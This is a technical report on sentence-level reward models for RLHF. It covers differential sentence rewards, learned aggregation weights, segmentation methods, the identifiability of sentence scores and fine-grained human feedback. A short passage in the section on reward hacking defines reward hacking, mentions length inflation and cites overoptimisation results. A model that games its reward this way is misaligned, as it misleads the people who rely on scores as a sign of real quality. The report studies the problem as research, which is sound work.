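# Sentence-level reward models: how they work, how well they generalise, and what they do to reward hacking and policy quality

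## Reward models and the size of the unit they score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it on people's judgements of answers and then use its scores to push a language model towards answers that people prefer. Most reward models return one number for a whole answer. A sentence-level reward model returns one for each sentence, so a useful sentence can score well even if an irrelevant one follows it.

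In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring each sentence as a compromise between scoring whole answers and scoring individual tokens. They reported gains both in predicting human preferences and in the language models they trained with the scores. How well those gains support the title's claim depends on the kind of generalisation meant and on what the sentence-level model is compared with.

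### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers fine-tune this model on prompts paired with good answers to produce the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. Researchers call the language model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token given the text so far, and the later stages of training change that rule.

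Annotators compare answers because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In a pair they take from the PRISM dataset, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the longer answer. A label of this kind records which answer the annotator preferred but not the reason, which here may have been the name, the caveat or both.

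To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the rejected one, then

P(preferred answer wins) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

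and the loss for the pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l). Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.3 and the rejected answer 0.3. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. Scores of 101.3 and 100.3 would give exactly the same loss as 1.3 and 0.3, so a score means something only beside the score of another answer to the same prompt.

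The policy then generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

averaged over prompts x and over answers y from the policy π. The logarithm grows as the policy gives an answer more probability than the SFT model would, so it acts as a charge for drifting, and β sets the price. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the usual name "KL penalty". Developers want the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a policy that drifts far enough can start to produce answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

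### One score at the last token

A response-level reward model scores a response only once, although the policy chooses every token in it. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the usual open-source implementations of PPO assign the learned reward to the last token and zero to every earlier one. (The KL penalty still applies at each token.) Because the learned reward is zero at every token but the last, reinforcement-learning researchers call it sparse. Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which token choices helped the outcome and which hurt it, a difficulty that *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) identifies as the credit assignment problem.

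The algorithm credits each token with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, this sum is the same for every token. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) likewise notes that, in translation systems, a reward at the end of the output amounts to a uniform reward on every token. An irrelevant closing sentence in a high-scoring answer therefore gets the same credit as the sentence that earned the score. These errors average out over many samples, but this requires more data. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists higher gradient variance and lower sample efficiency among the effects of sparse rewards. Many PPO implementations add a second network that estimates, at each token,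 the reward still to come. This can recover some of the missing detail, though the network has to learn it from the same single score.

Sparse rewards can still work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classifies the reward in RLHF as "noisy sparse" and the reward in board games, where reinforcement learning has done very well, as sparse. Response-level reward models also have a long record of success in practice. The argument for scoring smaller units is that the same training might then produce better results.

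### Four sizes of unit

The table shows invented scores at four unit sizes for a three-sentence answer to the prompt "How do I stop bread going stale?" The last sentence of the answer is irrelevant.

| Unit | The answer with its scores |
|---|---|
| Response | Keep it in a closed bag at room temperature. Do not put it in the fridge. My cousin owns a bakery. (1.2) |
| Sentence | Keep it in a closed bag at room temperature. (0.9) Do not put it in the fridge. (0.6) My cousin owns a bakery. (−0.3) |
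| Segment | Keep it (0.1) in a closed bag (0.5) at room temperature. (0.3) Do not put it (0.1) in the fridge. (0.5) My cousin (−0.1) owns a bakery. (−0.2) |
| Token, opening sentence only | Keep (0.1) it (0) in (0) a (0) closed (0.3) bag (0.2) at (0) room (0.1) temperature (0.2) . (0) |

The scores here add up from row to row to make them easier to read. Actual models combine them with an aggregation function, such as an average (Yin and colleagues) or a weighted sum (Qiu and colleagues).

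Annotators judge whole responses, so a response-level reward model doesn't need a theory of how the parts combine. But its score doesn't show which parts of a response are good or bad. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two translations that both score 70. One has several minor errors, while the other has major errors that could keep a reader from understanding the original. A policy that receives only the score can't distinguish the two cases.

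Token-level scoring, at the other extreme, gives feedback on every token. The objection is that tokens often mean little alone. Yin and colleagues point to entries in the Llama 3.1 vocabulary such as "Brit", "ce" and "redd", whose contribution depends on later tokens. A reward model that processes text from left to right has to score them before it processes those later tokens. Whole words can pose the same problem. In "Do not put it in the fridge", whether "not" makes the advice good or bad depends on the noun five words later. Qiu and colleagues add that human annotators also find it very hard to give preferences between single tokens.

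The objection is plausible but not decisive. Zhong and colleagues extracted token scores from a policy trained directly on preference pairs, and reported that their method matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data. Ramos and colleagues also improved translations with token-level rewards, but they took those rewards from a metric that marks spans of text as minor, major or critical errors. Every token in a span received the same score, so the scores reflected errors in whole spans rather than in individual tokens.

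Yin and colleagues divide text into segments automatically, starting a new one wherever the SFT model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as the entropy of its predicted probabilities, rises above a chosen cutoff. They reason that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than the start of the next one. The segments can be up to about twenty tokens long. Their boundaries depend on the SFT model and the cutoff, and may not fall where a reader would put them.

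Sentences have boundaries that readers recognise, and most make a claim or a suggestion that somebody could assess. Qiu and colleagues compare sentence-level scoring to marking an essay, where the marker evaluates pieces and then forms an overall grade. In practice, mathematics and code are hard to divide into sentences, because a full stop may belong to a decimal or a function call. One sentence can also contain both a correct claim and a false one, and its value can depend on the sentences around it. For example, the mention of the cousin's bakery would become relevant if the next sentence passed on the cousin's advice. A preference between whole answers also doesn't provide a score for each sentence. Qiu and colleagues infer these scores from changes in the reward model's output as the response grows, while other researchers pay annotators to label each sentence.

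Process reward models are closely related to sentence-level reward models. They score each step in a chain of reasoning, and a step may be a sentence. But they usually score it for correctness, which is a narrower criterion than whether people would like it. Qiu and colleagues note that step labels typically require manual annotation or a compute-intensive search over possible continuations.

Some papers use "sentence-level reward" to mean a single score for the whole output, which this report calls a response-level reward. Zhong and colleagues use the term for a reward that evaluates only the overall performance of a response. Ramos and colleagues use it for a single score for a whole translation, which is natural in machine translation because the text to translate is often one sentence. When such papers find that token-level rewards beat sentence-level ones, they have compared scoring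 tokens with scoring complete outputs, so the finding is not evidence against a model that scores each sentence of a longer answer.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

Qiu and colleagues use "generalization" to mean accuracy on preference data that the reward model was not trained on. They test it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 examples covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each example has a better and a worse answer, and accuracy is how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. Both answers are complete, and the test does not involve the language model that the reward model is used to train.

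A response-level model learns from complete answers, but to score the second sentence of a five-sentence answer, it must be given a text that stops after two sentences. A low prefix score (the model's output for the prompt and the response so far) might then reflect poor content or only that the answer is unfinished. High accuracy on pairs of complete responses does not establish which explanation is correct.

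A reward model's scores can become less accurate as the policy changes. In the standard pipeline, the reward model learns from the SFT model's answers, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's answers may not fix this. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits those answers will generally differ from the version that best fits the later policy's answers. They address this by giving more weight to training pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce.

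*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly can still produce a worse policy under RLHF than a less accurate one. A higher RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will produce a better policy.

### Reward hacking and measures of quality

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a form of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised against a smaller reward model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Making answers longer is an obvious way to hack the reward, because people and automatic judges both tend to prefer longer answers.

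A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. This selection depends only on the score of each complete response, so a best-of-N result for a sentence-level model tests its aggregated score and gives little evidence about whether the individual sentence scores are right.

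Researchers often evaluate the resulting answers by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed opponent's. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, uses 805 instructions. Its judge, a language model, outputs a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. The raw win rate is easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to give as much detail as possible.

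Their length-controlled win rate estimates what the figure would be if both sides wrote answers of equal length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's outputs:

P(model m beats baseline b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x ).

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, φ is the effect of length, the θ terms are the general strength of each model, and the last product accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected rate. For the same GPT-4 model, the range shrank to 41.9–51.6%. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. It corrects only for length, so other biases, such as a judge's preference for bulleted lists, remain.

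A win rate also depends on the opponent and the judge. AlpacaEval's standard version compares models with GPT-4 Turbo, using a judge based on the same model. Qiu and colleagues compare each trained policy with the SFT model it started from, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. A win rate of 50% in their results therefore means no improvement over the SFT model, and their win rates cannot be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

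## How sentence scores are learned from preferences between whole responses

Qiu and colleagues split each response into sentences and define each sentence's reward as the change in the reward model's output from the start of the sentence to its end. They combine these rewards into one response score, then train the model on preferences between whole responses by applying the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to that score.

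They train on 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response. An AI system supplied the feedback in this dataset, although the paper's title refers to human preferences. They first fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, then train it as a reward model with one pass over the pairs. For comparison, they train response-level and token-level models on the same data with the same settings.

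### Splitting a response into sentences

A splitter that cuts after every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark works on plain prose but not on mathematics and code. It would break "Set the rate to 0.05 and call model.fit()" into three fragments. Punctuation also differs between languages, so a rule-based splitter has to identify the language first.

Qiu and colleagues instead split responses into sentences with SaT (Segment any Text), a pretrained neural network for finding sentence boundaries that Frohmann and colleagues published in 2024. They use the three-layer version, sat-3l. They split very long sentences a second time, because a long passage would otherwise get one score, much as a whole response does. They insert a special END token after each sentence, and the reward model gives its output there. They don't split the prompt, because the policy doesn't write it.

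The END token gives the network a fixed place to output a sentence's score. Without it, the network outputs the score at whichever token ends the sentence. Qiu and colleagues also trained a version without END tokens, and the policy it produced won 45.96% of comparisons with the policy from the standard version. Controlling for length raised this to 49.98%, which almost eliminates the token's apparent benefit.

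They also compared segmenters with one, three and nine layers by the win rates of the resulting policies. The one-layer segmenter did worst, which they attribute to poor segmentation. The nine-layer segmenter beat the three-layer one by 0.06 percentage points, but training took 19.7% longer. That gap is too small to be meaningful, because the benchmark has 805 prompts and reversing a single verdict moves the win rate by 0.12 points. The sat-3l row in the detailed results also doesn't match the main results table, which uses the same segmenter. The ablation supports avoiding a bad segmenter, but it doesn't show which of the other two is better.

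An early observation suggests that the sentence is a natural unit for a reward model. When Qiu and colleagues trained a token-level model, it put most of the reward on tokens at sentence boundaries, although nothing in its training marked those tokens as special. This is likely because a network that processes text from left to right has the whole sentence available only when the sentence ends, which makes the boundary a sensible place to read off a score. The score there could still apply to either the sentence just finished or everything written so far.

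### Boundaries from uncertainty and from rewards

Yin and colleagues instead cut where the SFT model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability that the SFT model gives it. After "Keep it in a closed", the model might give most of its probability to "bag" and "container", so the entropy is low and the segment continues. After a full stop, the next sentence could begin in many ways and the entropy is high. Their usual cutoff is 1.75. If they measure entropy with natural logarithms, this is the uncertainty of a choice between about six equally likely tokens.

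A lower cutoff produces more and shorter segments. Yin and colleagues tried four values and found that 1.5 gave weaker policies than values from 1.75 to 2.25. For the better values, they report average segment lengths of 10 to 22 tokens, which they equate with about 3 to 7 words. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an English token is usually most of a word. The segments are shorter than most sentences, but how much shorter is uncertain.

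Yin and colleagues also trained a sentence-level model as a baseline. It splits text at punctuation marks including commas, colons and semicolons as well as full stops, so "For a crusty loaf, use a paper bag" would count as two sentences. It also uses the network's outputs directly as scores instead of taking differences between them. Its results are therefore not a test of the method that Qiu and colleagues propose.

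An earlier approach used the rewards themselves to set segment boundaries. In *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) begin with a reward for every token and start a new segment at each "pivot token", where the reward changes sharply from the token before. They argue that splitting at punctuation often fails to isolate the part of a text that matters. For example, if "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect" is split at the comma, the first half is false, though the whole sentence is true. Splitting only between sentences keeps this example intact, but the same problem can occur across a full stop, as in "A bee is a kind of fruit. That is incorrect."

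Li and colleagues also give a formula for the trade-off between large and small units. Let r_t be the true reward of token t, r_k the reward given to every token in segment k, K the number of segments, and c² the noise in each segment's score. The total error is

Σ_k Σ_{t in segment k} (r_t − r_k)² + c²K.

Suppose four tokens have true rewards of 0.4, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. One segment covering all four would get their average, 0.1, and the error would be 0.36 + c². Splitting it in the middle changes the error to 2c², so the split reduces the error if c² is below 0.36. Scoring all four tokens separately gives an error of 4c², which is always worse than 2c².

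The formula assumes equal noise in units of every size, so it understates the case for larger units if a single token is harder to score than a phrase. The method is also somewhat circular, because Li and colleagues use token rewards to find the boundaries even though they report that these rewards vary one to two orders of magnitude more than sequence-level signals. To keep noise from creating tiny segments, they switch between a positive and a negative segment only when the change is more than a brief fluctuation. They then train only on segments whose reward has the same sign as the reward of the whole response. The policy therefore doesn't learn to repeat or avoid a bad segment in a good response.

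### The reward of one sentence

With the sentences marked, the obvious way to score one is to read the reward model's output at its END token. But that output is a prefix score, which also reflects all the earlier sentences, so a helpful sentence after a poor opening could still have a low one. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract the previous prefix score. If p_i is the prefix score after sentence i, and p_0 is the score of the prompt alone, the differential reward of sentence i is

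d_i = p_i − p_(i−1).

The table reuses the three-sentence answer about stale bread, with new invented scores. The next step of the method produces the weights in the fourth column.

| Text added | Prefix score | Differential reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.2 | | | |
| Keep it in a closed bag at room temperature. | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Do not put it in the fridge. | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
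| My cousin owns a bakery. | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Response score | | | | 0.52 |

The prefix score after the last sentence, 1.3, is still higher than the score after the first. Only the subtraction shows that the remark about the bakery made the answer worse. The subtraction takes almost no extra computation, because one pass through a left-to-right network produces the prefix score at every END token.

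A differential reward depends on what comes before the sentence. If the answer repeated the advice about the closed bag, the second copy would probably add little to the prefix score and so get a small reward. This seems right for repetition, but if two equally useful sentences overlap, changing their order could swap their rewards.

Qiu and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues (2023) with using a similar subtraction to detect toxic sentences. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) uses one in general reinforcement learning. It learns a score for part of an episode, such as the first fifty moves of a game, and uses the differences between these scores as rewards for single steps. Its training data are richer than preference pairs, which each supply only one comparison between two totals. Each episode comes with a numerical total, and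 the scores of its two parts should add up to that total wherever the episode is cut, so an episode of a hundred steps supplies about a hundred equations.

### Combining the rewards into a response score

To compare two responses, the model needs one score for each. Qiu and colleagues use a weighted sum,

R = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_n d_n,

and let the network learn the weights. They add two output layers beside the one that produces the reward. One turns the complete response into a vector q, the query. The other turns each prefix into a vector k_i, the key. The weight of sentence i is

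w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j).

This is the softmax function, which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. (The paper's formula starts the sum in the denominator at j = 0. Read literally, this would add a key for the bare prompt and make the sentence weights sum to slightly less than one. The calculations here start the sum at j = 1.) In the bread example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.40 + 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.52.

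The weights are meant to make a sentence count for more if the text up to the end of that sentence is close in meaning to the complete response. This alone would favour late sentences, since the text up to the end of the last sentence is the complete response. But separate learned layers produce the queries and keys, so training can give any sentence a large weight if that helps predict the preferences.

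Each prefix score appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign in its own sentence's reward and once with a minus sign in the next sentence's. Collecting the terms gives

R = w_n p_n + Σ (w_i − w_(i+1)) p_i − w_1 p_0,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1. In the example, this is 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.6 − 0.5 × 0.2, which is again 0.52. So the response score is a weighted mix of prefix scores, in which the coefficients add up to zero and some can be negative.

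This form shows how strongly the preference labels affect the score at each point in the text. Raising p_2 by 0.1 raises the reward of the second sentence by 0.1 and lowers the reward of the third by the same amount. The response score rises by only 0.01, because the weights of the two sentences are 0.3 and 0.2. If the weights instead increased through the response, as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a higher p_2 would lower the response score. Training could then lower the score of a good unfinished answer, making its last sentence appear to achieve more.

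### Equal weights

With no information about which sentences matter most, equal weights look like the natural choice. With differential rewards they undo the method. If every weight is w, all the intermediate prefix scores cancel and

R = w (p_n − p_0).

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so p_0 cancels too when the loss compares them. This leaves w times the difference between the scores of the two complete responses, which is a response-level reward model. The intermediate prefix scores don't affect the loss, so training doesn't constrain them. Qiu and colleagues point this out and give it as the reason for learning the weights.

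Their experiments, however, implement equal weights as an average, with w = 1/n, where n is the number of sentences. Two responses to one prompt often differ in length, so their weights differ and the prompt's score no longer cancels. In the bread example, the average is (1.3 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.37, while a six-sentence answer with the same final prefix score would get about 0.18. Qiu and colleagues say that the averaged version degenerates into a response-level model, but they do not discuss the division by n.

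The division needn't make the model less accurate, because the network reads the END tokens and could learn to give longer responses proportionally larger final scores. Until it learns this from the data, however, the average pulls the scores of long answers towards zero. This penalises length in good answers and rewards it in answers whose final score is below the prompt's score.

### Which choices improve accuracy

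Qiu and colleagues trained four versions of the sentence-level model to separate the effect of taking differences from that of learning weights. The table gives their average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent, using the paper's abbreviations.

| Sentence score | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix score, read directly | 78.09 (VA) | 79.80 (VW) |
| Differential reward | 78.00 (DA) | 80.72 (full method) |

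Most of the improvement comes from the learned weights. They add 1.7 points when the model uses prefix scores directly and 2.7 points when it uses differences. Taking differences adds 0.9 points with learned weights and nothing with a plain average. The sampling error is about 0.7 points for an accuracy near 80% on 2,985 examples, so the benefit of taking differences is less certain than the benefit of the weights.

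The modest size of that benefit is less surprising given the rewriting above. VW and the full method both score a response with a learned weighted sum of its prefix scores. The weights are positive and sum to one in VW, but sum to zero in the full method. The two methods differ much more in how they define a sentence's reward than in how they score a complete response, and RewardBench tests only the scores of complete responses.

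The result for DA agrees with the collapse. The full method beats the response-level baseline by 2.7 points, which puts the baseline at about 78.0, the same as DA. Splitting the text and inserting END tokens therefore seem not to improve accuracy by themselves. Qiu and colleagues attribute their gain to modelling sentences because all the models had the same data and settings. But the full method also has two output layers that the response-level baseline lacks. A fairer test would give a model the same learned mixture over arbitrary points in the text, such as every twentieth token. If that model did equally well, the gain would come from combining scores from several points in the response rather than from modelling sentences.

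The results for policies trained with these variants are harder to interpret. The VA policy won 40.10% of comparisons against the policy from the full method, and the response-level policy won 44.0%, so averaging prefix scores looks worse than not splitting the response at all. But in the experiment without END tokens, the VA policy beat the response-level policy with a raw win rate of 57.63%, higher than the full aggregation's 54.91%. Its length-controlled win rate was 49.78%, lower than the full aggregation's 52.24%. Qiu and colleagues describe their aggregation as the best overall on both measures, but it comes second on raw win rate.

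Yin and colleagues also use VA, with segments in place of sentences. They treat the network's output at the end of each segment as that segment's reward and average these rewards over the response. Because the network's input also includes everything before the segment, the output could equally well be a score for all the text so far, and the loss does not determine which of the two it is.

Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data. In one pair, the question is which trees live longest. The preferred response names the bristlecone pine and gives its age as about 4,000 years, while the rejected one talks generally about soil and climate. They conclude that preferred responses have better parts on average, and advise choosing the aggregation function to suit the task and the dataset. With a sum, a response could win by having more parts of middling quality. An average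 removes that advantage, but it also lowers the score of an answer that adds a useful but less important point. For safety, the minimum might be better than either, since one dangerous sentence can spoil an otherwise good answer. Learned weights reduce the need to choose an aggregation function in advance, but they add more ways to fit the same labels.

### Many divisions fit the same labels

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two response scores, so different sentence rewards that produce the same gap give the same loss. In the bread example, with the stated weights, rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.3 give a response score of 0.52. Rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 give the same score, but the sentence about the cousin's bakery now has the highest reward. If the weights and the response score are fixed, n − 1 of the rewards in a response of n sentences can still be chosen freely.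 The weights can change too, since only the product of weight and reward enters the sum.

The labels don't even determine whether a sentence's reward is positive. If 0.5 is added to the reward of every sentence in every response, all response scores rise by 0.5, because the weights sum to one, and the gaps between them stay the same. The reward for the bakery sentence goes from −0.3 to 0.2, so an apparent flaw becomes an apparent merit. A network can produce this shift by raising each prefix score by 0.5 for every END token in the prefix. A plain average of segment scores also leaves the sign undetermined.

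*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves a related result for reinforcement learning in general, using a standard model in which people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour has the larger total reward. In tasks that can end early or late, two reward functions that differ by a constant at each step can predict identical preferences but have different best policies. Adding a positive constant encourages a policy to prolong the task, and adding a negative one encourages it to stop. For text, prolonging the task means writing more sentences, so a policy trained on the unweighted sum of the shifted rewards would receive an extra 0.5 for each additional sentence. Qiu and colleagues keep the weights during policy training, so the shift adds the same total to every response, regardless of length.

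More labels would help with only some of this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) classifies changes to a reward function by the kinds of data that cannot reveal them. Comparisons without errors reveal only the order of the totals. If people make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the data also reveal the size of the gaps between totals, because a preference that holds 73% of the time implies a smaller gap than one that holds 95% of the time. Even exact totals would not reveal some changes, such as moving reward from one sentence to a neighbouring one, because the sum stays the same.

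In practice, the network can't divide the reward among sentences independently for each response, because it uses one set of parameters for all 64,000 pairs and similar sentences recur in different responses. If answers with an irrelevant closing remark tend to lose to similar answers without one, the easiest way to fit the pairs is to give such remarks a low reward. This is probably why the learned scores can look sensible, but they depend on correlation. If stronger language models wrote most of the preferred responses and also tended to close with an offer of further help, the reward model could credit the offer for quality that came from the rest of the answer. The preference labels would not correct this error.

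Another way to deal with the ambiguity is to choose a rule for dividing the total. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, describe the contributions of individual sentences as "underdetermined" by a response-level reward. They keep an ordinary response-level model and don't retrain it. For each sentence they write several replacements, put each one into the response, and record how the score of the whole response changes. They summarise these changes as a vector that represents the sentence's influence on the score. A rule based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties divide a fixed sum, then turns the vectors into a positive number u_i for each sentence. The sentence receives

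r_i = R · u_i / Σ_j u_j,

so the sentence rewards always add up to the response score R.

The replacements provide information that preference labels lack, and the reward model only ever scores complete responses, as it did in training. The rule for dividing the score among sentences is a convention. Chen and colleagues say they chose the bargaining rule for its mathematical properties and that other rules with similar properties would also work. Because every u_i is positive, all the sentences in a response get rewards of the same sign. If the bread answer scored 1.2 and the three shares were a half, a third and a sixth, the irrelevant bakery sentence would still receive a reward of 0.2.

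The rule can also fail to distinguish good influence from bad. When the influence vectors are at right angles to each other, the condition that defines the shares makes each share proportional to the length of its vector. Reversing a vector doesn't change its length, so a sentence that is much worse than its replacements would get the same share as one that is much better. Chen and colleagues design the division for fairness between sentences and stable training, and it may serve those purposes, but it doesn't recover judgements of individual sentences, which the annotators never gave.

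Qiu and colleagues illustrate their learned scores with a reply to a student who is thinking of dropping out of college. Their model gives high rewards to two sentences that advise the student to find the courses causing trouble and to meet an advisor, and a low reward to a third that complains about how dull school is. Most readers would probably agree with that ranking, but it comes from one selected example, and the model's RewardBench accuracy would be the same if each response's total score were divided among its sentences in many other ways. Checking whether the sentence scores are right in general requires labels for individual sentences.

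## Learning from labels placed on individual sentences

The direct way to score a sentence is to have a person judge it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the errors in individual answers and trained reward models to predict those marks. They argued that people struggle to compare two long answers reliably when each contains several kinds of error.

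### Marking the errors in an answer

Wu and colleagues' main task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with the prompt. "Who sang the song I'm Coming Out?" is ambiguous because Diana Ross recorded it in 1980 and Amerie covered it in 2003. They fine-tuned a T5-large model on 1,000 examples, then had 15 crowd workers, selected through a qualification task, give feedback on its answers to another 3,353 questions.

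| Error | Unit | Agreement between two annotators | Training data for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | 83% | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without |
| False, or unverifiable from the passages | Sentence | 92% | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 6,821 pairs of answers |

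The units of text to label were chosen based on what annotators could agree on. Two annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error. These agreement rates include agreement by chance, which can be high. For example, annotators judged 75% of answers incomplete, and two people assigning that label at random at the same rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

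Annotators checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so a remark that was both false and irrelevant was marked only as irrelevant. If a sentence was marked only for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, Wu and colleagues left it out of the training data for factual errors to avoid treating false remarks as true.

The error labels took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as the preference labels collected for comparison. For that time and money, a worker either marked and corrected one answer or compared all six pairs among four answers. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each new task needs its own error types and units.

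### One reward model for each kind of error

Wu and colleagues trained a classifier for the first two kinds of error. They put a separator token before each sub-sentence or sentence, and at that token the classifier, a Longformer, predicts whether the text that follows contains an error. The reward is +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The classifier processes the whole answer at once, so it can use later text, such as "That is incorrect", to classify an earlier sentence.

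Missing information can't be marked at a particular place in an answer, so Wu and colleagues trained the third model on pairs of whole answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. They built the pairs automatically by matching answers to the passage sentences that the annotators' corrected versions were based on.

On held-out data, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly and the factual model 77.8% of sentences. If the held-out data have the same mix of labels as the training data, a model that never predicted a factual error would score about 68%, only 10 points lower than the factual model. But the factual model caught more than 80% of the errors in direct answers to the question, where most factual errors occurred.

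The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for a reward model trained on overall preferences. Wu and colleagues infer from this that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. Some of the gap may come from the automatic matching, since a fixed procedure labels pairs more consistently than people do.

### The same reward, split between sentences

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on toxic language without collecting new labels. They used Perspective, an existing classifier that gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Each sentence received a differential reward, equal to the fall in the output's toxicity score from the start of the sentence to its end. These rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the complete output. The response-level reward was one minus that toxicity, so the two methods ranked outputs identically. They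 differed in when the reward arrived, which makes this an unusually clean test of sentence-level credit.

The policy, GPT-2 large, continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity among them. This maximum averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the response-level reward and 0.081 after training with the sentence-level reward. Perplexity, where lower values suggest more fluent text, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the response-level reward but only to 9.77 with the sentence-level reward.

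Perspective supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so these toxicity figures measure how well each policy optimised its reward. The sentence-level run also had a lighter KL penalty (β = 0.1) than the response-level run (β = 0.3). A lighter penalty usually lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent. The sentence-level policy was better on both measures, so the penalty alone probably doesn't explain its advantage. However, the outputs were at most 48 tokens long, so each had only a few sentences to distinguish.

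### When relevance and completeness conflict

For question answering, Wu and colleagues added the three rewards, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. They then varied the relevance weight. The table shows the results on the test questions, scored by the same reward models.

| Policy | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
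|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | |
| Trained on overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | |
| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

With the standard weights, the policy made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences, and human annotators who checked 200 answers found the same. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. Its answers were no more relevant than the SFT model's.

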